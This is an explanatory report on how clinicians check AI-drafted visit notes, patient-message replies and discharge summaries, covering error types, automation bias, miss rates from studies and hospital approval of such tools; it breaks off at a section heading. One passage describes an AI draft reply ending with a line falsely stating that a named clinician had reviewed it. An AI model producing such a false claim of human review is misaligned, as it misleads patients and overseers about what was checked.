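# Human review of AI-generated clinical text, and how hospitals approve the tools that write it

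## What AI writes in a clinic and who is supposed to check it

Physicians spend roughly two hours in the electronic health record (EHR), the software that stores patients' records, for every hour they spend with patients, according to *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026). Much of that time is spent writing. Generative AI, software that produces new text from statistical patterns in very large collections of writing, can now draft a good deal of it: visit notes, replies to patients' messages, summaries of the medical record, and answers to clinical questions. Health systems that allow this usually require a clinician to check the draft before it enters the record or goes to the patient.

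"Human in the loop" means that a person must review an AI output before it takes effect. For clinicians, the rule is "trust but verify", meaning they may use the draft but must check it before they sign or send it. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, clinicians judged an AI note-writing tool safe provided they checked its drafts, because these sometimes contained invented details and omissions. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, calls the clinician the "final filter" and warns that this role assumes people review effectively and consistently, which they often don't.

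### Four kinds of text, and what to check them against

One invented patient can illustrate all four. Mr Hale is 58 and sees his family doctor because his chest tightens when he climbs stairs. He mentions his brother had a heart attack at 50. He also says he stopped taking his statin, a cholesterol drug, two weeks ago because it made his legs ache.

His doctor uses an ambient scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the visit note from it. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) traces the route from sound to note. A microphone picks up the voices in the room, and the device turns the signal into numbers by measuring it thousands of times a second. Speech-recognition software converts those numbers into a transcript, choosing among word sequences based on how probable they are given the sound. Further processing groups the speech by speaker and labels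 each speaker as doctor, patient or someone else. A language model then writes the note piece by piece from the transcript and instructions about format. Each stage works only from the output of the previous one, so any words the microphone missed are lost, as is anything the doctor saw but didn't say aloud.

The draft then comes back to the doctor, who reads it, corrects any errors, and signs. Sign-off means that a clinician accepts a text into the record, or sends it, and takes responsibility for it.

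The clinician checks the draft mostly against her own memory of the visit. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* that the check generally has to wait until the consultation is over, and then depends on her remembering what people said and meant. This is harder after several similar patients in a row, or when she leaves the notes until the evening. People also remember information better when they have produced it themselves than when they have only read it, and AHRQ suggests that clinicians who use a scribe may recall their patients' details less well than if they had written the notes. If so, using the tool weakens the memory that clinicians need to check its output.

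A week later Mr Hale sends a message asking whether he should restart the statin. He uses the patient portal, a website or app for writing to the care team, which nearly 90 per cent of US health systems have. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, the COVID-19 pandemic raised message volume by 157 per cent, and it has stayed high. Software inside the EHR can now put a draft reply under the message for the doctor to edit, send or ignore. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers early live trials in which clinicians made little use of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. To check a reply, the doctor needs the patient's message and his record, which shows the statin, the dose and the last blood test result. She also needs enough medical knowledge to judge whether the advice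 is sound.

Suppose that Mr Hale then spends four days in hospital. A language model can use the notes, test results and drug orders from his stay to draft a discharge summary, which tells the next doctor what happened there. *CuraView* (2026), which describes a system for detecting false statements in discharge summaries, tests each sentence against the patient's own record rather than general medical knowledge. A human reviewer also needs to check the record, because "Started on a beta blocker" is a sensible sentence about a man with chest pain but may still be false for Mr Hale. The record is long, though, and a full check requires the reading that the summary is meant to save.

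Finally, his doctor may ask an AI tool which drug to try in a patient who does not tolerate statins. The answer concerns medicine in general, and the doctor has to check it against guidelines and published studies. This case least resembles the usual picture of a checked draft. The doctor may have nothing to sign, because the answer takes effect through what she prescribes and need never enter the record. She is also checking the answer to her own question, which she quite possibly asked because she did not know the answer.

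A clinician's check involves different work for different documents. A doctor who doubts a discharge summary could resolve every doubt by reading the patient's record, if she had enough time. If she doubts a visit note, she may have no way to check it unless the product has kept the recording or transcript and lets her consult it.

### What goes wrong in a draft

A hallucination is a statement in an AI draft that nothing in the conversation or record supports. For example, "lungs clear" in Mr Hale's note is a hallucination if nobody listened to his chest. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same consultations through three commercial scribes, and two of them wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls. Some writers use the word more loosely. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation in outpatient clinics,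 counts any incorrect, misleading or fabricated text that the software presents as true. In its survey, 47 per cent of responding staff reported hallucinations, a figure that would presumably be lower under the narrower definition.

An omission is clinically relevant information that the draft leaves out. Mr Hale told his doctor that he had stopped his statin, but this is missing from the note. Answers to clinical questions can also have omissions, which *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) defines as missing steps, instructions or safeguards. Its example is a reply that it is common to feel worse in the first two weeks on sertraline, an antidepressant. A reader can judge that sentence accurate without noticing that something should have been added to it.

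Misattribution means assigning a statement or fact to the wrong person. For example, the note records the brother's heart attack as Mr Hale's own. Kuhn explains that this can happen when the software transcribes every word correctly but misidentifies the speaker, so that a doctor's question is recorded as a patient's statement. The resulting note reads quite naturally.

AI drafts can also get a word, a number or a side of the body wrong, and some of these mistakes are much easier to spot than others. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that an AI scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", an error a clinician would be unlikely to miss. The Alberta Medical Association gives a less obvious example, in which a draft note records the left knee when the patient complained of the right. The mistake is copied into an X-ray request and then a surgical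 referral, which are read by people who never heard the conversation.

Omissions have a reputation as the hardest error to catch, and there is a good argument for it. A reviewer can recognise a false statement when she reads it, but she has to recall missing information unprompted. If a draft says "Lungs clear", she can ask herself whether she listened to the patient's lungs, but if it leaves out his statin, nothing in the text reminds her of it. Omissions were also the most common error in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro and colleagues, 2025), in which medical residents and researchers read scripts based on 11 real visits aloud to two commercial AI scribes. The 44 resulting drafts contained 127 errors, and omissions made up 83 per cent of one product's errors and 54 per cent of the other's.

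A second difficulty is that every good note leaves things out, so even a reviewer who notices a gap must decide whether it is an error. *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, says that deciding what a record can safely omit takes judgement, whereas a transcript only has to be faithful to what people said.

It is less certain how far the argument holds for human reviewers. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), tested eight designs for using AI models to check clinical notes. Each design scored flawed notes and correct versions of the same notes. When the flaw was an added or altered fact, the designs scored the flawed note lower 79 to 94 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. When the flaw was an omission, they did so only 50 to 63 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent is chance. But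 the same paper cites an experiment with draft messages to patients in which physicians caught omissions about as often as errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Reviewing a visit note is a different task, because it relies on memory, but the result suggests that people may be poor at finding both.

### Why a careful person misses errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and so miss its errors. Researchers first described it in aviation. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the readers reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion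 was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

Those numbers are not a reliable guide to clinical text, because the experimenters simulated the AI and chose its error rate, and because a rating on a scale is much less to accept or reject than a page of prose. Ekstrom calls it an open empirical question how automation bias works when the output is the whole account of a visit. Still, Preston and colleagues argue that a scribe's note is especially difficult to review because most of it is likely to be accurate, and a clinician who keeps finding the drafts good enough may read them more and more quickly.

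Vigilance decrement is the fall in attention over time when errors are rare. Unlike automation bias, it worsens as the tool improves. AHRQ notes that the less often a system fails, the less alert its users may be when it does. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 paper, reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. These conditions can all apply to a doctor signing the day's notes at seven in the evening.

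### How many errors get through

A simple relation ties these pieces together:

errors that reach the patient or the record = drafts × share of drafts with an error × miss rate

The miss rate is the share of draft errors that the reviewing clinician fails to correct. The relation assumes that each faulty draft has one error, but Biro and colleagues found an average of 2.9 per draft. When drafts contain several errors, the relation should use the average number of errors per draft instead of the share of drafts with errors.

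The last two terms are both hard to estimate. The share of drafts with an error depends heavily on what counts as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues used AI models to count failures and had clinicians check samples. They found a verified failure in 31 per cent of 565 notes, but on a sample of the same notes the figure ranged from 28 to 97 per cent depending on the standard of review. (They work for Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems, though none of the scribes was its own.) The study did not measure what a signing clinician would have caught, so it cannot be used to estimate the miss rate.

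The share of faulty drafts can also affect the miss rate. A better model makes fewer errors, so fewer drafts are faulty. If clinicians relax as a result, they miss a larger share of the errors that remain, and the number that get through falls by less than the model's improvement would suggest.

### Checking a text and reviewing a tool

A clinician checks one draft at a time, and that check can affect only the miss rate. Institutional review, a health system's own process for approving and monitoring an AI tool, is a second safeguard. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) sets out what it should involve. Before launch, a team should define what the tool is for, test it locally where possible, list the risks and name the people accountable for them. After launch, someone should track errors and safety reports, and review the tool again when the vendor changes it.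 An institution can therefore act on every term of the relation, by choosing a tool that makes fewer errors, restricting where clinicians use it, and giving them the time and information they need to check drafts properly.

A hospital's approval of an AI tool and clinicians' review of its text are not fully independent safeguards. Joyce and colleagues list human review among the common measures that a health system adopts to reduce a tool's risks, and they caution that automation bias can undermine it. When a hospital approves an AI scribe because clinicians will read every note, the soundness of that approval depends on how well they read. Preston and colleagues say that an organisation relying on this check is responsible for deciding when it happens, how long clinicians get for it, and what they can consult.

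Institutional review is easy to confuse with the work of an institutional review board, the American name for a committee that reviews the ethics of research on people or their data. In the study by Biro and colleagues, the board at MedStar Health, an American health system, approved the researchers' use of existing patient data without fresh consent. That approval covered only the study. Whether MedStar's doctors should use either scribe with their patients is a question for whoever governs clinical software. Researchers can test a tool that no hospital has approved, and hospitals can put one into daily use without it being part of any research project.

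Many of these products reach hospitals without an outside regulator approving them first. Joyce and colleagues note that many AI documentation tools fall outside the authority of the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, and that some fall outside any federal regulation. In Britain, according to Preston and colleagues, ambient scribes typically do not count as medical devices either. Most of the responsibility therefore falls on the hospital that adopts the tool and the clinician who signs what it writes.

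## Draft replies to patients' messages

A clinician's check should be more likely to work on a draft reply than on other AI-generated clinical text, because the reply is short, the patient's message sits beside it, and the record is a click away. More than 100 health systems already use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

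### From message to draft

Most of the published trials in working clinics used Epic, an American EHR, together with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked at a large Dutch academic hospital. When a message arrived, a smaller model sorted it into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, the written instructions a language model receives. The software added the patient's message to the prompt, along with selected items from the record such as age, allergies, current drugs and future appointments. GPT-4 then wrote a reply.

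A draft can take into account only the items selected for the prompt. When Mr Hale asks whether to restart his statin, the model has his message and his list of drugs, but it has his last cholesterol result only if the hospital chose to include it. The clinician may not know which items the model received. At the Dutch hospital, clinicians could not see the prompts, and the hospital's agreement with Epic prevented the researchers from publishing them.

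The clinician sees the message and the draft together and has two options, which American hospitals label "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply". The first opens the draft as ordinary text, which she can send unchanged, edit or delete. The Dutch hospital deliberately left out any button for sending a draft from the first screen, so clinicians had to open a draft before sending it. Its rules also required them to review each draft, but opening a draft doesn't show that a clinician has read it.

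An example from an American trial illustrates the problem. Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, reproduce a draft of 103 words about a patient's knee and elbow pain. It ends with a line stating that a named person had reviewed and edited the message, although at that point nobody had. In this case the physician did edit it, and sent a reply of 59 words. Had she sent the draft untouched, the line would have gone out with it. (Whether a clinician really reviewed a message also matters legally in California, which exempts reviewed messages from its rule on disclosing AI.)

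### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

The MedStar Health group that tested two ambient scribes also tested how well physicians check draft replies. It worked with Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory, and published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025 as *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Biro and Ratwani also describe their experiment in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*. The researchers showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft to edit. The physicians came from 13 clinical sites, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The patients were fictitious, and no message reached anyone.

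Four of the 18 drafts contained errors:

- One had a typing error in the name of a drug.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One answered a patient with signs of a possible blood clot without conveying how urgent this was.
- One answered a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood and which needs urgent treatment. The draft contained general advice about stomach viruses.

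These errors need different checks. A physician can find the misspelt drug by reading closely, and the vaccine error by knowing the current guidance. To catch either of the other two, she has to work out from the patient's message what might be wrong, then notice that the draft doesn't address it. Nothing in a calm, well-written paragraph about stomach viruses prompts her to do that.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address each error adequately, according to a summary by epocrates, a clinical reference service. They most often missed the error in the case of the child with ketoacidosis, which only five physicians caught. On average, physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and one physician caught all four.

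Medical Economics adds that 35 to 45 per cent of physicians, or seven to nine people, sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so for each faulty draft at least four must have edited something but left the error in. Those four would look like careful reviewers to any hospital that monitors its edit rate, the share of a draft's words that clinicians change before sign-off.

In a survey afterwards, 19 of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them, 16 said they reduced mental workload and 15 considered them safe to use. Only one physician had caught every error, so at least 14 of those 15 had just "sent" a faulty draft.

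### How much weight the simulation can bear

The study had a small sample of 20 participants. If they were a random sample of primary care physicians, 13 misses out of 20 would be compatible with a true miss rate between about 41 and 85 per cent, and even 41 per cent would be poor for a safeguard. A more serious limitation is that the study used only four errors. These cannot represent everything a language model gets wrong, and a different four might have produced a very different miss rate, however many physicians took part.

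The artificial setting may have skewed the result in either direction. A physician who knows that the child is not real may read less carefully than she would at work. But she may also read more carefully, because she knows that researchers will look at her answers and she may have fewer interruptions than in a clinic.

Data from real use weaken another objection, that the experiment contained far more errors (four in 18, or 22 per cent) than a physician would meet in practice. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined drafts that the live system at Stanford Health Care had produced for real messages. Two versions of an automated checker flagged 307 and 350 of 1,570 drafts, or 20 and 22 per cent. A physician then read 100 of the drafts, half flagged and half not, and found errors in 57. At least seven of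 those 57 must have been among the 50 that the checker had passed, so the checker was probably undercounting.

Errors as the Stanford team defined them are therefore about as common in practice as in the simulation, and perhaps more so. But that definition covered 59 kinds of error, including a lack of empathy and advice that didn't fit the clinic's usual procedures. Drafts that could lead a parent to keep a child with ketoacidosis at home are presumably much rarer, so the objection does hold for the most serious errors.

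Physicians would not necessarily do better in practice. If errors were rarer, vigilance decrement could push the miss rate above two-thirds. The researchers suggested that it had already affected their participants, because most of the drafts were sound. That seems unlikely in a session of 18 messages, with more than one in five drafts faulty. They also suggested automation bias, confirmation bias (being less critical of a draft that fits one's expectations) and functional fixedness (struggling to think of another answer after seeing one). These are all plausible, but the results cannot distinguish between them.

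The most important gap is that no group of physicians answered the same messages without AI. A tired doctor writing from scratch might also mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug or not know the latest vaccine guidance, so the experiment cannot show how many errors the drafts added. A hospital would want to know that before buying the software. The gap matters much less if the hospital wants to know whether it can rely on review to correct faulty drafts, because the physicians mostly did not correct them.

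Ratwani, who directs MedStar's human factors centre, drew a similar conclusion at an event in March 2026, reported in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). He said that 75 per cent of physicians miss the error in a draft, which is true of the ketoacidosis message but higher than the average across all four. His argument, which doesn't depend on the difference, was that people are generally poor at tasks that require sustained vigilance, so it isn't appropriate to treat the human in the loop as a safeguard "in all circumstances". He and Biro have proposed highlighting critical details such as drug names, which might have helped with the misspelling but would not have helped the child.

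### How drafts change what doctors advise

An earlier experiment, done in 2023 at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, did compare replies written with and without AI (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024, *The effect of using a large language model*). The researchers used GPT-4 to invent 100 cancer patients, each with a question about symptoms, and an oncologist corrected the cases to make them realistic. Six radiation oncologists first answered 26 messages each in their own words, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them clinically acceptable to send.

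The replies that the doctors wrote themselves averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited versions 160. Two other physicians coded every reply for ten kinds of content. GPT-4's drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell the patient to come in, urgently or not, or to state what the doctor would do next. The drafts contained more education, more advice on self-care and more instructions about what to do if things got worse. The researchers found no significant difference in content between the edited replies and the drafts, but a clear one between the edited replies and those the doctors had written unaided.

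The doctors also agreed with each other more when they had a draft. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.10 to 0.52. Chen, Guevara and colleagues suggest that physicians may have adopted the model's assessment of the patient instead of using the draft to express their own. If so, a tool that hospitals introduce as a writing aid is influencing medical decisions.

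The findings may have a more benign explanation. The researchers asked the doctors to make each draft acceptable, and a doctor can accept a reply that she would never have written. Much of the added material may have helped patients, since a 34-word reply leaves little room for explanation. Greater agreement among the doctors could also be an improvement if the draft they agree on is sound.

In 11 of 156 assessments, or 7.1 per cent, the doctors judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm if sent unedited, and in one that it could lead to death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey the urgency of the situation, as did the blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts in the MedStar experiment. Even a model with extensive medical knowledge can produce a draft that leaves out the advice to go to hospital, and a doctor who anchors on that draft may leave it out too. In Mass General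 Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, Danielle Bitterman, one of the researchers, called human review "an essential safety step" but said it was not a complete solution.

### The Dartmouth estimate of editing

A Dartmouth College study that attracted attention in July 2026 analyzed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, according to the university's press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*. The release states that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than they would need to write a reply. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, made the stronger claim that drafts "often create more editing work than they save".

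In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated the amount of editing by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written independently. They did not measure editing time or watch clinicians edit drafts, and the press release leaves the time doctors spend on editing to future work.

The comparison works as follows. Software splits the clinician's reply into sentences, and a language model trained for the purpose looks for matching content in the AI draft. Anything in the clinician's reply without a match counts as an addition she would have to make, and anything left over in the draft counts as a deletion. Two fractions summarise the result:

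precision = share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply

recall = share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers

The score combines them:

edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has four, and two sentences match. Precision is 0.2, recall is 0.5, and the score is about 0.29. The best commercial model in the study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26 when its prompt described the elements of a good reply. The best small model, after special training, scored 0.25. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret these scores as a 25 to 26 per cent reduction in the clinician's edits.

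The score measures the saving over deleting the whole draft and then writing the whole reply, not the saving over working without AI. In the example, a clinician who starts from a blank page writes four sentences, while one who starts from the draft writes two and deletes eight. Deleting a sentence is usually quicker than writing one, so the draft might still save time, but the score can't show whether it does.

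The researchers also scored one clinician's reply as if it were a draft for another clinician, and the average was 0.24. By this measure, the best AI drafts were about as close to a doctor's reply as a colleague's would be. Much of the mismatch behind the low scores therefore reflects differences between doctors, who can answer the same message in several acceptable ways. The Boston experiment suggests that real editing would be lighter than the Dartmouth estimate, because doctors given a draft kept most of it. Lighter editing would save effort but leave more of the model's judgement in the reply.

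The test was smaller than the figure of 146,000 conversations implies. The team used about 144,000 of them for training and drew its test cases from the rest. It tested three small models on 300 real messages with new replies written by paid clinicians, 300 with the replies clinicians had originally sent, and 100 partly synthetic messages. To protect patients' privacy, it tested the three commercial models only on the partly synthetic messages. The press release also mentions a suggestion from "the portal's AI", which gives the impression that patients were receiving AI-drafted replies, but according to the paper, the hospital network does not allow the team's models on live messages.

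In the study, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 per cent of their replies, while small models without special instructions or training did so in 2 per cent of their drafts. Clinicians asked about medication in 30 per cent of replies, and the models in 5 per cent of drafts. The models offered a medical assessment in 89 per cent of drafts, compared with 34 per cent of clinicians' replies. They tended to give an answer when a clinician would have asked a question first. The press release gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

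A missing question is a form of omission. It became less common after the team trained the small models on examples that favoured the missing elements, and 29 per cent of the models' drafts then included questions about symptoms.

### Drafts in daily use

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers seven live trials, three of which report how often clinicians used the drafts. English and colleagues found that clinicians used 12 per cent of 21,323 drafts, and Garcia and colleagues reported an average of 20 per cent. In a trial by Afshar and colleagues, the figure was 17.5 per cent at first and 35.8 per cent at a later follow-up, after 17 nurses had joined the physicians. Nurses were the most enthusiastic group in the trial by English and colleagues, where more than 90 per cent of them believed the drafts improved efficiency, empathy and tone.

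Clinicians in live trials also seem much less willing to send a draft unedited than the physicians in the MedStar simulation. Afshar and colleagues found that clinicians sent only 2.6 per cent of drafts with little or no editing. Clinicians may be more careful with real patients. The difference may also be because clinicians at work can ignore a draft, whereas the simulation presented each one as something to edit.

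Use appeared higher at the Dutch hospital. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues followed 100 clinicians in 14 specialties for 16 weeks in 2024, during which they sent 919 messages. The clinicians started from the draft in 58 per cent of these, but in more than half of those, the message they sent had less than a 10 per cent word match with the draft. They kept a meaningful part of the draft in 227 messages, about a quarter of the total. The researchers say some clinicians may have opened the draft by accident when they wanted a blank reply. Use also varied between specialties, from 21 per cent in oncology to 100 per cent in orthopaedics, even though everyone had the same prompts.

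One example shows what a clinician's edit can add. A patient asked about giving a stool sample after a norovirus infection. The AI draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The physician recommended four weeks, explained what might follow if the result was high, and wished the patient a quick recovery.

The Dutch team also recorded how long clinicians spent reading and writing. Those who kept a meaningful part of the draft spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 for those who started from a blank page. But they spent 53 seconds reading before they began, compared with 34. Overall, they took 153 seconds and those who started from a blank page took 157, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians who opened the draft and then discarded nearly all of it took 171 seconds. Because clinicians chose when to use a draft, the messages in each group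 may have differed in difficulty, so these figures are only a rough guide to the drafts' effect on time.

American results are similar. Garcia and colleagues found no change in the time clinicians spent reading or writing. In the trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took about as long to reply, and sent longer replies. A study at New York University was more favourable. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per response, or 7 per cent, although reviewing and editing may offset it.

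The small time savings are unsurprising because the replies are so short. At the Dutch hospital, replies that clinicians wrote from scratch had a median length of 34 words. A draft saves little typing at that length, and the clinician still has to read the message, look at the record and decide what to advise. She also has to read the draft. If she saves time by skipping the reading or the thinking, she is no longer checking the draft.

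Drafts may still benefit clinicians without saving them time. Garcia and colleagues found that scores for task load and work exhaustion fell during their trial, even though the time spent on messages did not. Correcting a reply may be less tiring than starting one. Most of the MedStar physicians also felt that the drafts had lightened their work, although they missed two-thirds of the errors.

None of these time and usage figures shows that the replies were safe. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues measured how often clinicians used the drafts, how much they changed them and how long they took. They treat their rate of adoption as a sign of safe use, but they did not check the final replies for errors the clinicians had missed.

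Low use offers some protection, because errors in a draft don't reach the patient if the clinician ignores it. Suppose that one in five of 1,000 drafts is faulty, and that clinicians use 20 per cent of all the drafts and miss the errors in two-thirds of the faulty ones they use. About 27 faulty replies would go out. If use rose to 60 per cent and nothing else changed, there would be 80. These figures come from different studies and are only illustrative. They probably overstate the problem, since clinicians tend to pick the better drafts. In a sample of 42 live messages, Hong and colleagues found that clinicians' choices closely tracked automated measures of draft quality. But a hospital that improves its prompts to raise adoption should expect to lose some of the protection that low use gives, and the drafts would need to become more accurate to make up for it.

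## Visit notes written by ambient scribes

Clinicians can ignore a draft reply to a patient's message, but a draft visit note is harder to ignore. Every visit needs a note, and a doctor who recorded the consultation instead of typing notes has little else to put in the record. She can correct the draft but usually keeps most of it.

### From recording to note

Ambient scribes commonly write notes in the SOAP format, which has four sections. Subjective records what the patient reports, and Objective records examination findings and test results. Assessment states what the clinician thinks is wrong, and Plan states what she will do about it. To write the note, the software has to transcribe the conversation correctly, choose what matters and put each item in the right section.

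Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, checked the transcript and the note separately for errors. At Women's College Hospital in Toronto, they played recordings of four simulated family-medicine consultations to six commercial scribes and compared the results with a word-for-word transcript and physician-written notes. None of the scribes was consistently free of errors, and all six left out information.

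Some errors began when the scribes processed the audio. When the researchers added interruptions by other voices, one scribe put material from the interruption into the patient's note. Four others transcribed fragments of the interruptions but left them out when writing the note. Two scribes often failed to distinguish more than two speakers, and their notes attributed a third person's statements to the patient. If Mr Hale's wife came to his appointment and mentioned her own blood pressure tablets, such a scribe might list them as his.

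Other errors appeared only when the software wrote the note. One scribe had an excellent transcript but produced notes that the researchers rated good, while two with weaker transcripts produced excellent notes. Three scribes replaced precise terms with vaguer ones. "Colles fracture", a type of broken wrist, became "fracture" or "dog fracture". Three scribes put information in the wrong section, for example under Objective when there had been no physical examination. A later reader could mistake something the patient described for something a doctor had confirmed.

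A saved transcript therefore helps with only some of these errors. A doctor can compare it with the note to find what the language model dropped or changed, but this won't reveal anything missing from the transcript itself. According to The Hospitalist, concerns that patients mention in passing also tend to get lost, and the software may fill the gap with plausible wording that makes the omission harder to see.

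The Toronto ratings may overstate how well the products perform. "Excellent" meant strong compared with the other scribes, not fully accurate. The recordings also came from a public examination website, so vendors may have used them to train their software.

### The UC Davis pilot

UC Davis Health, an academic health system in northern California, tested a scribe with real patients in July and August 2024, before deploying one widely. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) reports the results. Thirty-one physicians volunteered, about three-quarters of them in family or internal medicine, and used the scribe for 7,545 notes.

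The team asked each physician to rate 20 of their own drafts, ten on each of two days. Most rated fewer, and the team collected ratings for 356 notes, or 4.7 per cent of the total. Physicians used a short form to report any of four kinds of problem and to rate how much harm each could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

| Problem in the draft | Notes affected | Notes in which it scored 4 or 5 |
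|---|---|---|
| Omission: information the physician would have included | 64 (18%) | 7 |
| Hallucination: information that nobody discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion: something from the visit that the draft got wrong or attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias: content or gaps that might lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Some notes had more than one problem. In all, 19 notes (5.3 per cent) contained an error that scored 4 or 5. If the rated notes were typical, about 400 of the pilot's drafts contained such an error.

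These three examples from the physicians illustrate the scale, and each error would look quite ordinary in a note. One draft attributed the spouse's anxiety drug to the patient, which scored 2. Another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain that the physician had not proposed, which scored 4. A third wrongly told the patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, which scored 5.

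Physicians had no concerns about 242 of the 356 drafts (68 per cent). Taylor and colleagues conclude that the notes were generally of high quality but that careful review is still essential. Both conclusions are reasonable, but the pilot didn't measure whether physicians reviewed the drafts carefully enough.

### Why the true error rates may be higher

The UC Davis physicians could report only the errors they noticed. They rated their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later but more than 21 hours later for a quarter of the notes. Nobody compared the drafts with the recordings. If the scribe left out a symptom the patient had mentioned and the physician had forgotten it, the draft counted as complete. The pilot therefore can't show what share of errors physicians miss.

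In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) judged the scribes' notes against a transcript. In Bristol, they recorded actors in eight simulated consultations and ran the recordings through seven scribes. Omissions made up 84 per cent of the errors, and the median number per consultation ranged from one to six, depending on the product. At UC Davis, physicians reported omissions in fewer than one note in five.

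Part of that gap comes from how the studies defined an omission. The Bristol team counted all clinical details from the conversation that were missing from the note, whereas the UC Davis physicians counted only those they would have written themselves. The Bristol figure probably includes some omissions that no doctor would mind. Some of the gap could also come from omissions that the UC Davis physicians overlooked.

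The severity ratings support the same conclusion. In Bristol, four doctors scored each error from 1 to 5, and 18.8 per cent of hallucinations scored at least 4, compared with 5.3 per cent of omissions. But omissions were so common that they accounted for 60 per cent of the severe errors. Hallucinations were also more likely to be serious at UC Davis, but there they outnumbered omissions among the serious errors, by nine notes to seven. One would expect this difference if physicians had missed many of the omissions, although the numbers are small and the products may have differed.

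The Bristol results also suggest what a doctor with limited time should check in a note. The scribes most often left out patients' worries and social circumstances, normal findings, and symptoms patients had described. They did best on a headache consultation in which the clinician gave a clear diagnosis and plan (a median of no errors), and much worse on a rash whose cause was uncertain (a median of five). In the consultation about a prostate problem, four of the seven scribes recorded a diagnosis the clinician had not proposed. Longer notes were no more reliable than shorter ones.

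The UC Davis physicians volunteered, which could bias the figures in either direction. Volunteers keen on a new tool may forgive its mistakes, or may learn sooner to say their findings aloud and so get better drafts. They may also read the drafts more attentively than colleagues would if the hospital required everyone to use the scribe, and so catch more errors. The ratings are also incomplete. Physicians too busy to fill in the form may also have been too busy to notice errors, but if physicians tended to fill it in when a draft had annoyed them, the reported rates would be too high.

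A study led by the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces, tested whether clinicians write better notes than AI scribes, which the figures above don't show. According to NEJM Clinician, 11 AI scribes and several clinicians wrote notes from the same recordings of five simulated visits, and six raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written each one. RT's *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes* reports that the AI notes scored lower in all ten areas of quality, including accuracy.

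But the clinicians in that study worked from a recording, not with a patient in front of them. A doctor writing up her twelfth visit of the day may do worse. The wider evidence is also mixed. *For the record*, a review, found that AI notes often score well for organisation and thoroughness, and that approval was highest for notes clinicians wrote with AI.

### What the edit rate measures

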